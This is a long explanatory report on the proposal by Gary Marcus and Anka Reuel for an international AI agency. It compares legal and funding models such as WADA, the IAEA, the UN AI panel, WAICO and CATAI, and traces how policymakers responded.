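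Measuring misinformation is different from penalising it. Researchers can estimate the total from a sample and publish the result without naming an author or removing a post. They can also tolerate mistakes, because one wrong label in a sample of 500 changes the result by only 0.2 percentage points, while a wrong penalty punishes someone who told the truth.

In the detector example, the program flags 65,000 of a million posts, and 49,000 of those flagged are true. Researchers can correct the total because they know roughly how many flags are mistakes, but they can't use the formula to tell which ones. If a government punished every flagged author, about three-quarters of the people it punished would be innocent.

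### Does the distinction hold in practice?

The European indicators are a good test because regulators may soon use them. Platforms sign the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation voluntarily, but since July 2025 the code has been part of how the EU enforces the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Amarasinghe and colleagues explain that a platform can cite its compliance with the code as evidence that it is reducing risks as the law requires, and that failing to comply may contribute to enforcement against it. Science Feedback now wants the European Commission to adopt its indicators, or something equivalent, as formal benchmarks.

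Any penalty would fall on the platform, not on the people who post. But a company facing a fine for too much misinformation could improve its score by deleting more posts. It would probably use automated detectors to find them, which would again put the 49,000 true posts at risk. A benchmark would also need to be far more accurate than the present figures. If regulators had set a limit of 20% for TikTok in spring 2025, they could not have determined from the reanalysis whether the company had exceeded it.

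Some of the indicators also come close to judging individuals. To compare popular accounts, Science Feedback labelled an account "low-credibility" if it had shared at least two false or misleading posts during the study period, so an account that was wrong in two of 1,000 posts would get the label. This is a reasonable way to calculate an average, but a government that obtained the list could use it to decide whose accounts to close.

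Researchers who only measure misinformation still have to decide what is false, and some of those decisions are political. If they include a national politics category, fact-checkers must rule on claims about the current government. A government that belongs to the agency may press for a definition of misinformation that favours it. Measuring AI's share of all online content would be less contentious, because whether a camera or a program made a picture does not depend on politics. But Marcus and Reuel asked about AI's share of misinformation, which nobody can calculate without first deciding what counts as misinformation.

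The agency could keep measurement separate from punishment if it published only percentages and their margins of error, kept account names secret, and let rival teams check its labels. It would also have to refuse requests to rule on particular statements and leave to others the study of penalties that Marcus and Reuel assigned to it. A government could still quote a high figure to justify a censorship law, but it could not claim that the agency had found a particular critic's statement false, the abuse the Reason Foundation feared most.

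## Could a neutral nonprofit hold authority over states and companies?

Marcus and Reuel wanted a non-profit with "buy-in" from governments, companies, universities and the public, but both of their precedents are intergovernmental organisations, whose members are states. The Reason Foundation pointed out this mismatch, noting that the IAEA is "not a collection of stakeholders". The difference matters because a body's legal form largely determines whom it can bind and who can vote.

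### What each legal form can do

A non-profit exists under the law of one country. In Switzerland, where many international bodies have their headquarters, it might be an association, whose members vote, or a foundation, which has a board but no members. An intergovernmental organisation exists under a treaty and has the powers its member states gave it.

| Can it... | Non-profit | Intergovernmental organisation |
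|---|---|---|
| bind states? | Only by contract, unless states back its rules with a law or treaty | Yes, if they have joined, and as far as the treaty goes |
| enter a company's premises? | Only if the company agrees | Only if the government has agreed, and makes the company comply |
| give its staff immunity from lawsuits? | No, though a host country can grant it | Usually, for their official work |
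| give companies a vote? | Yes | Rarely |

An inspector needs legal immunity. Suppose she reports that a company hid a dangerous test result, and the company sues her for defamation. A court will normally dismiss the case if she works for a treaty body, but if she works for an ordinary nonprofit, she may spend years defending herself, and her colleagues may write more timid reports.

Some bodies mix the two forms. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, is a Swiss foundation, but Switzerland has granted it immunities much like those of a treaty body. Companies, charities and patients' groups vote on its board alongside governments. This arrangement is close to what Marcus and Reuel described, except that the Global Fund gives grants and does not regulate the companies on its board.

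Treaty bodies usually let companies advise but not vote. Under a cocoa agreement published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, a council of member states is the highest authority, and people from the cocoa trade sit on a separate consultative board. The main exception is the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its conference, and each votes separately.

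An association can also become an international organisation. Lighthouse authorities founded an association in 1957 to harmonise the lights and buoys that guide ships. By October 2013 the association, IALA (2013), had a draft treaty to make this change. The preamble to the final treaty, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *国際航路標識機関条約*, mentions the association's founding and recognises its work. The treaty took effect in 2024. An AI agency could likewise start as a non-profit and seek a treaty later, but unlike AI companies, the lighthouse authorities were mostly public bodies already.

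### How a private foundation's rules gained public force

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) did something harder by winning government backing for its rules while remaining a private body. In 1998, French customs officers found a carload of banned drugs bound for the Festina cycling team at the Tour de France. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) responded by calling a conference, and WADA was established as a Swiss foundation in November 1999. Governments and the sports movement each held half the seats on its board.

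In 2003 WADA adopted a code that defines doping, sets standard suspensions and relies on a list of banned substances that WADA updates every year. The code binds athletes through a chain of contracts. The IOC required sports federations to adopt it to stay in the Olympics, and the federations required athletes to accept it to compete. These contracts allow testers to visit athletes at home. Leading athletes must say where they will be for one hour of every day, and three failures in a year count as an offence.

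Disputes go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Lausanne. National courts generally enforce its decisions because a 1958 treaty requires them to respect foreign arbitration.

Many governments cannot legally bind themselves to a private body's document such as the code, so governments negotiated a treaty through UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. It took effect in February 2007 and now has more than 190 parties. The parties commit to the code's principles and agree to restrict the supply of banned drugs and, where appropriate, to withhold money from suspended athletes and from sports bodies that break the code.

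The treaty reproduces the code for information only, so the code does not bind governments. The list of banned substances does, because it is an annex to the treaty. WADA, a private foundation, drafts changes to the list, and UNESCO sends them to all parties. A change passes unless two-thirds of the parties, or 127 of 190, object within 45 days. Any government can still opt out, but one that does nothing accepts the new list.

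Russia tested the limits of this authority. WADA demanded data from a Moscow laboratory at the centre of a state-backed doping scheme, received it late, and found that someone had altered it. In December 2019 WADA imposed four years of sanctions, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut to two a year later. WADA could not fine the Russian state or arrest anyone, but Russian athletes had to compete at two Olympics without their flag and anthem, which mattered a great deal to their government.

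### What AI would need to copy the route

WADA's leverage came from the IOC, which controls access to the Olympics, something athletes and governments badly want. The NBA and NFL never signed WADA's code because they don't need the Olympics to make money. An AI agency would need a partner that could deny developers access to something they cannot do without.

Few private organisations could play that role. A maker of AI chips could refuse to sell to developers who reject the agency's code, but it would lose customers and might break competition law. Governments are better placed because they can make compliance a condition of public contracts or of selling in their markets. But an agency that depended on them from the start would be less independent than WADA.

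The agency would also need a code precise enough to enforce. Sport has a list of banned drugs, and scientists largely agree on how to detect them in an athlete's urine. AI has no comparable list of forbidden properties, and people still dispute what counts as a biased model. Companies would have to accept a tribunal and agree in advance that refusing a test counts as failing it.

The way UNESCO's parties approve changes is the part most worth copying. A treaty that specified particular AI tests would be out of date before most countries had ratified it. If the tests were in an annex whose amendments took effect by default, the agency's experts could revise them every year, and governments could still opt out.

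The treaty supporting the World Anti-Doping Agency took effect just over seven years after the agency was founded. At the same pace, an AI agency founded in April 2023 would have its treaty in mid-2030. An AI treaty would probably take longer, because many governments openly want their own companies to win at AI, while none openly defends doping.

A nonprofit could gain some authority by setting technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is also a private Swiss association, and its members are national standards bodies. A World Trade Organization agreement requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A standard for auditing chatbots could gain some legal force this way without a new treaty. But industry experts do much of the work of writing such standards, so the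 result might not be neutral.

### Neutral between whom?

Marcus and Reuel used the word "neutral" twice but did not say whom the agency would be neutral between. It could mean neutral between states, between companies, or between people who disagree about which risks of AI matter, and a body can be neutral in one of these ways but not another.

An agency's neutrality between states depends partly on whether rival states believe in it. In 2024 reporters revealed that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for a banned heart drug three years earlier, and that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had accepted China's explanation that their food was contaminated. American officials accused WADA of favouring China. A Swiss prosecutor found no bias, but WADA had appointed him, and the critics were not satisfied.

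American officials have the same suspicion about AI. When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, a US representative said that Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. She also called the selection process "nontransparent". The American government objected even though IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026) lists two nominations from the United States, and the UN allows no nationality more than two seats.

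Marcus worried more about neutrality between companies. In June 2023, eight weeks after the essay, he said he feared regulatory capture by the dominant firms. Vice-President Kamala Harris had met technology executives in May, and scientists had barely been included. He thought that if the big companies wrote the rules without outside input, the rules would probably be wrong.

A rule can favour large companies without naming them. Suppose every developer must buy a safety audit that costs $5 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million spends 50%. The audit may still be worth requiring, but someone other than the large company should decide whether a cheaper audit would be enough.

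Marcus thought that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but that his sincerity didn't matter because other companies, such as Microsoft, could race ahead whatever he wanted. So an agency should not depend on the goodwill of the executives who support it. Marcus wanted "independent voices" at the table, including scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society.

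This demand is in tension with the essay, which gives large technology companies the same role as everyone else, to provide guidance and buy-in. The two are compatible if companies can advise but not vote. WADA instead drew half its board from the sports movement it was supposed to police, and later had to add independent members to its executive committee.

Neutrality between views of AI risk is the hardest kind to design. Marcus's May 2023 slides, *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, sketch a bleak future and an optimistic one. The bleak one begins when "AI Safety" people, who worry mainly about catastrophe, and "AI Ethics" people, who worry mainly about harms like bias, fail to agree on the problems or the solutions. In the optimistic one, governments create a global agency in 2023, but Marcus does not explain how it would get the two camps to agree.

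Marcus was not neutral himself, since he wanted the world to build a different kind of AI. An agency whose research followed his view would annoy developers who think better training will fix the models, and he would probably see one that followed their view as captured by industry. Funding teams from both sides and publishing their disagreements would be more honest than looking for a director with no opinion.

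Who has a vote also affects which risks an agency addresses first. Before a UN meeting in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions on AI. Governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which carries the UN's announcement. An agency run by governments might therefore spend its first years on training and equipment, and one run by scientists and charities on testing, though both could call themselves neutral.

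### Who speaks for "society at large"?

The Reason Foundation asked who would choose the public's representatives. Marcus lists scientists, ethicists and civil society, but this doesn't answer the question, because nobody elects these people and they may want different things from the public.

ILO member governments must choose their workers' and employers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative unions and employers' organisations. Others can challenge a choice, and the conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote. This works fairly well where unions are free and badly where the government controls them.

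This model would be harder to copy for AI. Workers have unions, but people whom a chatbot has slandered or turned down for a job have no organisation to represent them. Most countries also have no leading AI laboratory, so most company delegates would come from businesses that buy AI. That might be an advantage, since buyers also suffer when the product is unreliable.

In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that soon brought in charities and academics and publishes guidance on responsible AI. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it had found no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes. That is only one member's judgment, but it points to a real danger that the proposed agency could include everyone without changing how the companies behave.

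### The United Nations' panel and Dialogue

Governments have since created international bodies for AI, and the design of these bodies shows how much authority states are willing to share. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up two of them, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue. Both exclude military AI, so neither can address much of what the essay might mean by "peaceful".

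The UN Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 panel members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applicants. The first term began on 12 February 2026.

The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to the United Nations Information Center, but they serve as individuals, so someone who works for an AI company can join without speaking for it. No more than two members can share an employer. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest when they apply, and members must disclose theirs while they serve. The resolution does not say that a conflict disqualifies anyone.

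The panel's chairs come from both sides of the debate about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, is best known in that debate for warning about losing control of AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, for her work on disinformation. The panel can bring these views together because it only describes the evidence, in one main report a year, and may not prescribe policy.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every government has an equal seat, and companies, charities and academics can take part in the plenary. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, helped lead the session on safe and trustworthy AI. The scientific panel had released its first assessment on 1 July. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, published the same day, Finlay (2026) contrasted that event with the G7 summit in June, where she saw a table set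 for heads of state and technology executives while everyone else looked on.

The Dialogue becomes less open as it nears decisions. It meets for at most two days a year, and its two chairs, appointed by the General Assembly's president, write a nonbinding summary. After the 2027 meeting, the chairs are to hold consultations among governments to seek "common understandings" on priorities, taking other contributions into account.

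### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own international AI body in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as bringing together governments, technology companies, universities and international organisations, much the same mix as in the Economist essay.

The agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 created a more conventional body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) calls it an "independent intergovernmental international organization". A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Any state can join,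 and the council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Companies and charities are not on that list, but the council can set up working groups that might include them.

WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities. None of these involves inspecting companies, though members may push the organisation in other directions. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran asked for a department of AI ethics and raised the military use of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

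WAICO is weakest on neutrality between states. China proposed it, hosts it and keeps the official copy of the agreement. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as Brazil and Serbia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The number of signatories had grown by October, but no G7 or EU country had joined, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. China has invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. In November, China's ambassador in Washington also invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If either accepted, the organisation would look much less like a Chinese club, but neither has much reason to join a body whose founders have already settled the rules.

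China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. The ministry counted 38 founding members by then.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it may do | Companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Assess evidence without prescribing policy | Individuals can sit, but not as representatives |
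| UN Global Dialogue | Every government has a seat | Discuss AI and publish the chairs' summary | Take part in meetings, but do not negotiate |
| WAICO | Any state can join | Council decides on co-operation and standards | Neither members nor observers |
| Marcus and Reuel's agency | Not specified | Develop policy and build tools | Give guidance, with no voting rule |

None of the three new bodies admits companies or civil society as equals with governments. At the Shanghai launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Marcus and Reuel had asked for a seat for "the world's publics", which differs from a seat for every nation, especially where the public cannot vote its government out.

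### Starting without a treaty

Chesterman and Hall (2026) come closer to the essay in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that "need not begin as a universal treaty body". Simon Chesterman, the law professor who suggested a nuclear-style bargain for AI, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They want a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies to start the work and gain legitimacy over time. Companies would be part of the conversation "but not owners of it".

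Chesterman and Hall see the main conflict as one between public authority and private power, not between East and West. They would therefore start without the United States and China if necessary. The countries they say could lead include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

Starting with a coalition of willing countries would avoid years of waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree, but most of the leading developers would be outside its jurisdiction. Its audits would be voluntary until members made them a condition of selling AI in their countries. Those countries together are a very large market, and a developer might fear losing access to it as much as a swimmer fears missing the Olympics.

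## Who would pay for it?

A coalition formed without a treaty would have no dues from treaty members. Marcus and Reuel's essay comes closest to a funding model in its last line, which calls for a non-profit "with support from governments, big business and society". That support could mean money, or only the guidance and buy-in they had asked for earlier. Other appeals also leave funding unspecified. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* faults an open letter for demanding guardrails "without saying who pays for them".

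The agency would also have had to fund outside work, because Marcus and Reuel wanted it to provide "independent support" for detection tools that companies might not find profitable. A body that holds meetings and publishes guidance can run on a few million dollars a year, but one that pays for outside research needs far more.

### From the TED stage to Geneva

Marcus left the question of funding open in the discussion after his TED talk. According to two machine-generated summaries of the recording, he did not know whether the United Nations or a group of countries would act, or whether philanthropists would have to fund a global body. He also mentioned workshops to bring the parties together. One of the summaries gets the interviewer's name wrong in places, so they are a fair guide to the options he raised but not to which he preferred.

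By early May, Marcus was asking philanthropists for help. He explained why in July in *Jumpstarting AI Governance*, writing that international agreements often take many years and repeating his worry about regulatory capture. He wondered whether philanthropists could pay for something faster and more independent than governments and companies would produce together.

Marcus announced the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI (CATAI) at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, where he had proposed a CERN for AI six years earlier. He founded it with Reuel and Karen Bakker, a geographer at the University of British Columbia. Its first philanthropic partner was Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up with his wife Pam. Marcus did not say how much Omidyar Network was giving, but he expected to announce other partners soon.

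CATAI was ready to launch less than three months after the essay, which is very quick for an international institution. But it began with support from only one of the three groups named in the essay's last line, "society", and that support came from one wealthy donor.

### Governance in a box

CATAI would provide "governance-in-a-box", a package of ready-made tools, training, advice and recommended practices for regulating AI. Marcus wanted to offer it at minimal cost to countries without the expertise to design their own rules, and each country could adapt it. The tools would cover audits and examinations before release, and address bias, unreliability and misinformation.

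Suppose a health ministry with no AI specialists wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice to people with diabetes. The box might contain a draft rule requiring a test before release, several hundred questions with answers that doctors have checked, software to run the test, and a course for the ministry's staff. The ministry would translate the questions, adapt them to local medicines and diets, and decide what score a chatbot needs to pass.

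Marcus expected the box to spread quickly because governments already agreed on general principles and mainly lacked ways to enforce them. He also thought countries would be safer acting together. A developer that earns 0.2% of its revenue in each of 60 countries can afford to leave one of them, but leaving all 60 would mean losing 12% of its revenue. The essay said companies would gain from common rules, and Marcus added that training fewer models would cut emissions.

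This is a much more modest idea than a global agency. Governments would be CATAI's customers, not its members, so they would have no vote on which tools it offered. CATAI could not make a government use the tools or a company submit to a test. Two countries could use the same tools and set different pass marks, which would leave some of the patchwork that Marcus and Reuel complained about. The tools also include no equivalent of ICAO's notices of differences.

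CATAI kept the essay's combination of policy and technical tools, and it didn't need anyone's permission to start. It would have been most useful to poorer countries, which would otherwise have to choose between copying European law and having no tests.

The flaw in this business model was that CATAI would need more money from donors as more countries adopted the box, since the countries would pay very little. Copying the software would be cheap, but each country would also need training and advice. Suppose the box cost $5 million to build and each country then needed $200,000 of help a year. That help would cost $2 million a year for ten countries and $12 million for 60. CATAI would also have to rewrite its tests as chatbots changed.

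### What became of CATAI?

Bakker died in August 2023, a few weeks after the launch. TechRepublic had described Marcus at the summit as chief executive of the "newly created" centre. His World Economic Forum profile, which has a 2026 copyright notice, still gives him that title, but it may have stayed online after the work stopped.

Beyond such mentions, a search for CATAI's name turns up no website, toolkit or report, no country that used the box, and no figure for Omidyar Network's grant. CATAI may not have closed, since a charity can stay registered while doing little, and governments do not always publicise the advice they take. But a package shared by dozens of countries would be hard to miss, so CATAI probably never delivered one.

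Omidyar Network remained interested in AI. In December 2023 it announced $30 million for the field, Axios reported. The initial recipients included a trade-union technology institute, a project that runs public assemblies on AI, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that was to expand its work on auditing AI systems. CATAI was not named in this first selection, but Omidyar Network was by then funding another organisation to do one of the things CATAI had promised.

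### What each kind of money buys

An international agency could draw on several sources of income, and each would give someone influence over it. The amounts in the table are rough, in US dollars, and current unless a year is given.

| Source of money | Example | Rough size | What can cut it off | What the payer influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues from member states | CERN | $1.5 billion a year | A large member withholds its share or leaves | Budget and programme, by vote |
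| Dues from member states | IAEA, regular budget | $500 million a year | The same | Budget and programme, by vote |
| One government | UK AI Security Institute | $90 million a year | A change of government or a spending review | Priorities |
| Voluntary pledges | International network of safety institutes | $11 million, pledged in 2024 | The pledge runs out | The choice of project |
| Company fees | Drug reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration | Over $1 billion a year | Companies stop applying | Deadlines and terms of review |
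| Philanthropy | Gates Foundation's gifts to the World Health Organization (WHO) | $531 million in 2018–19 | The foundation changes its strategy | The choice of subject |

The British institute serves one country, yet its budget is nearly a fifth the size of the IAEA's regular budget. The network's whole pledge, which is for research on AI-generated content, would fund the British institute for about six weeks. Governments are clearly willing to pay for testing AI, but so far they have spent mostly at home.

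Dues are the most reliable of these sources because states have a legal duty to pay them. An IAEA member that falls two years behind loses its vote. CERN bases its members' dues on national income. If an AI agency did the same, the United States and China would owe the most. If either stayed out, the other members would have to pay more or accept a smaller agency.

Dues can still be an unreliable source of money. In the 1990s the United States withheld more than $1 billion from the United Nations in protest at its inefficiency. After President Trump announced in January 2025 that the country would leave the WHO, the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. Members can also keep an agency underfunded without leaving it. Governments allowed the IAEA's regular budget almost no growth after inflation from the mid-1980s until 2003, although its inspectors had much more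 work after they learned in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme.

Company fees could raise plenty of money. If five developers each had revenue of $20 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would bring in $100 million, slightly more than the British institute's budget. But the fees would in effect be donations, because Marcus and Reuel's agency could not withhold anything from developers. Drug companies, by contrast, pay the American regulator because they can't sell a new medicine without its approval. Any AI company that disliked an audit could stop paying, and in this example the agency would lose a fifth of its income.

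Companies also gain influence when the fees are compulsory. Every five years, the American drug regulator negotiates the terms with the industry before Congress renews them, and it commits to review deadlines in return for the money. Patients, who don't pay the fees, benefit from quick decisions but might prefer that the regulator spend some of the money on checking drugs already on sale.

Philanthropists can act without asking a parliament or a customer, which is why Marcus turned to them. But they tend to choose what they pay for. Most of the Gates Foundation's money for the WHO comes with a stated purpose, often polio, so the organisation cannot simply move it to another disease.

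Relying on donors is risky for an AI agency because they have already taken sides on which risks matter. According to Axios, Omidyar Network explicitly meant its $30 million to put immediate harms ahead of existential risk, after focus groups named racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property as priorities. Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organisation whose poll Marcus and Reuel cited, four grants worth about $4.4 million between November 2024 and February 2025, under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". An agency that relied on either donor would find it hard to give both kinds of risk the attention that Marcus and Reuel wanted. It could take money from both and cap each donor's share at 20%, but then it would need at least five donors.

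### The case for an interim institution

The most detailed plan for funding such a body with private money came in September 2024, when the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think-tank, published *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. In it, Harris and Deb (2024) asked one or more philanthropists for a gift in the "tens of millions of dollars". David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and used to work on responsible AI at Meta. Anamitra Deb ran the responsible technology programme at Omidyar Network.

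Their argument starts from what they call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than governments can regulate it. They expected that creating a stable intergovernmental regulator could take years or even decades, and thought each day of delay let companies release more systems without safeguards. Foundations could fill the gap because they hold "risk capital", money they can spend quickly on projects that may fail.

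The interim institution would have 50 to 60 experts working full-time in one place for three years. Their main job would be to help any government writing an AI law with legal drafting, technical advice, translation and even legislative strategy. They would also design a licensing system for AI that countries could adopt later, look for ways to detect harm, and help standards bodies work together. Within three years the United Nations could take over the institution and its assets. Harris and Deb wanted "interim" in the name to acknowledge that such a body would eventually need a democratic mandate.

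The proposal's main precedent is CNN founder Ted Turner's 1997 pledge of $1 billion to the United Nations. Turner had hoped to cover the American debt to the UN, but instead he set up a separate United Nations Foundation to pay for UN causes. UN officials help to govern how that money is used, and the foundation later attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors. This is good evidence that private money can help an international body through a crisis, and that the body can keep some control over the money. But Turner was helping an organisation that governments had founded half a century earlier, whereas the interim institution would have no member states.

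The budget would cover the advice service but not the shared computing. If each of 55 experts costs $250,000 a year, including travel and offices, three years come to about $41 million, which fits "tens of millions". But Harris and Deb also wanted a global version of the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers shared computing power and data. A US government task force had estimated that the American version alone would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Harris and Deb hoped to reduce the expense by making companies reserve some capacity for researchers, but the institution would have no power to do that, so governments would have had to pay for the computing or compel companies to provide it.

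CATAI was the closest thing to a trial of their plan. Harris and Deb mentioned it as an example of infrastructure "already in development" and described it in almost the same words that Marcus had used at its launch 14 months earlier, but they named no country it had helped. The main job of the institution they proposed was very close to governance in a box, yet they did not explain why philanthropists should found it instead of expanding CATAI. Deb worked for CATAI's first funder, so he was better placed than most to know how it was doing.

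CATAI's record weakens the claim that the speed of philanthropy is a decisive advantage, because the donor and the founders moved fast and no public product followed. It doesn't show that a well-funded version would fail, since a full-time staff of 55 could do far more than a few founders with other commitments.

The United Nations also moved faster than Harris and Deb feared. By July 2026, within two years of their paper, the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue were both operating. Neither gives ministries what they need to write and enforce AI laws, so that part of the case for an interim institution still holds.

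### Half a billion dollars, and no agency

In 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a programme worth $500 million over five years. Its co-chairs are the MacArthur Foundation and, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Humanity AI*, Omidyar Network. MacArthur's announcement lists five priorities, none of which is an international institution: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

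A shortage of money does not seem to have been the obstacle. Harris and Deb estimated that American foundations gave at least $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, or about $50 million a year, with roughly a third for governance and policy. Humanity AI doubles that yearly rate, and its budget could pay for the interim institution's 55 experts 12 times over.

The coalition's members make most of their grants separately but also share a pooled fund, whose first awards in 2026 show what the coalition prefers. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000, $10 million for an open call, and $3 million for AI Civics, which will begin with community discussions in American libraries. The ten grant recipients include the Partnership on AI and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Harris and Deb had mentioned alongside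 CATAI, but not CATAI itself. A $500,000 grant would pay for two of the interim institution's experts for a year, at $250,000 each.

The Ford Foundation also explained that each recipient had already shown that it could shape the debate on AI. This is a sensible way to choose, but it works against a new international institution, which has no record. CATAI had almost none after three years. Other foundations may be more willing to take risks. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has committed $75.8 million to AI for public purposes, with an emphasis on the Global South, where governance in a box would have been most useful. But it too has spread its money across many organisations.

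The IAEA's own history offers a better model for a philanthropist who wants an agency that lasts. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to set up a reserve of reactor fuel that countries could buy if their normal supply failed. The offer required governments to add $100 million in money or fuel, and the IAEA to take the steps needed to create the reserve. The United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates provided the money by 2009, and the IAEA's Board approved the reserve in 2010.

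A donor could make an offer like Buffett's for AI, paying for the first 55 experts only if, say, 20 governments promised to cover the cost from the fourth year. That would show early on whether any government wanted the agency enough to pay for it. The process would be slow, though. The fuel reached its store in Kazakhstan in 2019, 13 years after Buffett's offer.

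## How did policymakers and technologists respond?

Marcus and Reuel wrote that no solution would succeed unless both governments and companies supported it. In the months after their essay, a surprising number of senators, executives and scientists seemed to agree, but most supported only part of the proposal. International rules were the most popular part, and hardly anyone took up the idea of a nonprofit.

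### Pichai, Hinton and the United Nations

Marcus and Reuel claimed one supporter in their essay, writing that the time for an international agency had come, "as Google CEO Sundar Pichai himself said on April 16th". Pichai had said something weaker. He appeared that day on the American television programme 60 Minutes, but nobody mentions an agency in the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* International action comes up only once, when the narrator includes "treaties among nations" in a summary of what Pichai thinks society needs. In a separate clip, Pichai predicted that countries would develop AI treaties over time, according to Neowin's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for global AI regulations*. Das (2023), in *AI is dangerous, can threaten national security, society needs to adapt*, reported that he had compared such treaties with the nuclear Non-Proliferation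 Treaty.

Pichai backed global rules, but he expected treaties eventually, whereas Marcus and Reuel wanted their agency immediately, and a treaty doesn't need an agency. The journalist Robert Wright described Pichai's position more accurately that week in *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023), which discussed it alongside the essay and a Financial Times article that suggested placing some AI research "in the hands of an intergovernmental organization". The investor Ian Hogarth, who wrote the article, went further than Marcus and Reuel by proposing to take the profit motive out of the most dangerous work. Two months later the British government chose him to lead the taskforce that became its AI safety institute.

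Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to a New York Times interview Marcus quoted, Hinton thought the best hope was for leading scientists to work together on ways to control the technology. Marcus wrote that Hinton had reached "a very similar place" on his own. Both supported joint research, but Hinton also thought companies should not scale up their systems until they knew whether they could control them, a position closer to the pause letter than to the essay. He did not call for an agency in the passage Marcus quoted.

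Marcus also sought official backing. In Fox News' *AI expert taps UN officials*, he said that he was consulting people at the United Nations and UNESCO, and that progress had been "really spectacular", though such consultations do not commit either organisation to anything. He reported a lot of interest from governments but named none, saying that much of the work had to happen behind the scenes because there were so many parties to please. He also wanted ordinary people around the world to influence the agency's decisions, and had started to collect opinions in live discussions on Twitter.

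### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Marcus had a much bigger audience on 16 May, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the session, opened by playing a fake recording of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing in *Transcript*.

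Altman had told Marcus just before the session that he supported an international agency. Marcus recalled a few weeks later that this surprised him. He replied that Altman should tell the Senate, but never expected him to.

Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, asked which existing American agency could deal with the dangers Marcus had described. Marcus said several could help, but the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks and so much to keep up with. He added that he had also suggested an international agency in The Economist.

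Durbin did not find nuclear research a helpful precedent, because the American government had been involved in it from the start. He said a new American agency might control American companies but could do nothing about what came from abroad, and he asked how anyone could give an international body the authority to regulate everyone fairly. The essay had left this question open, and Marcus replied, "I think that's probably over my pay grade."

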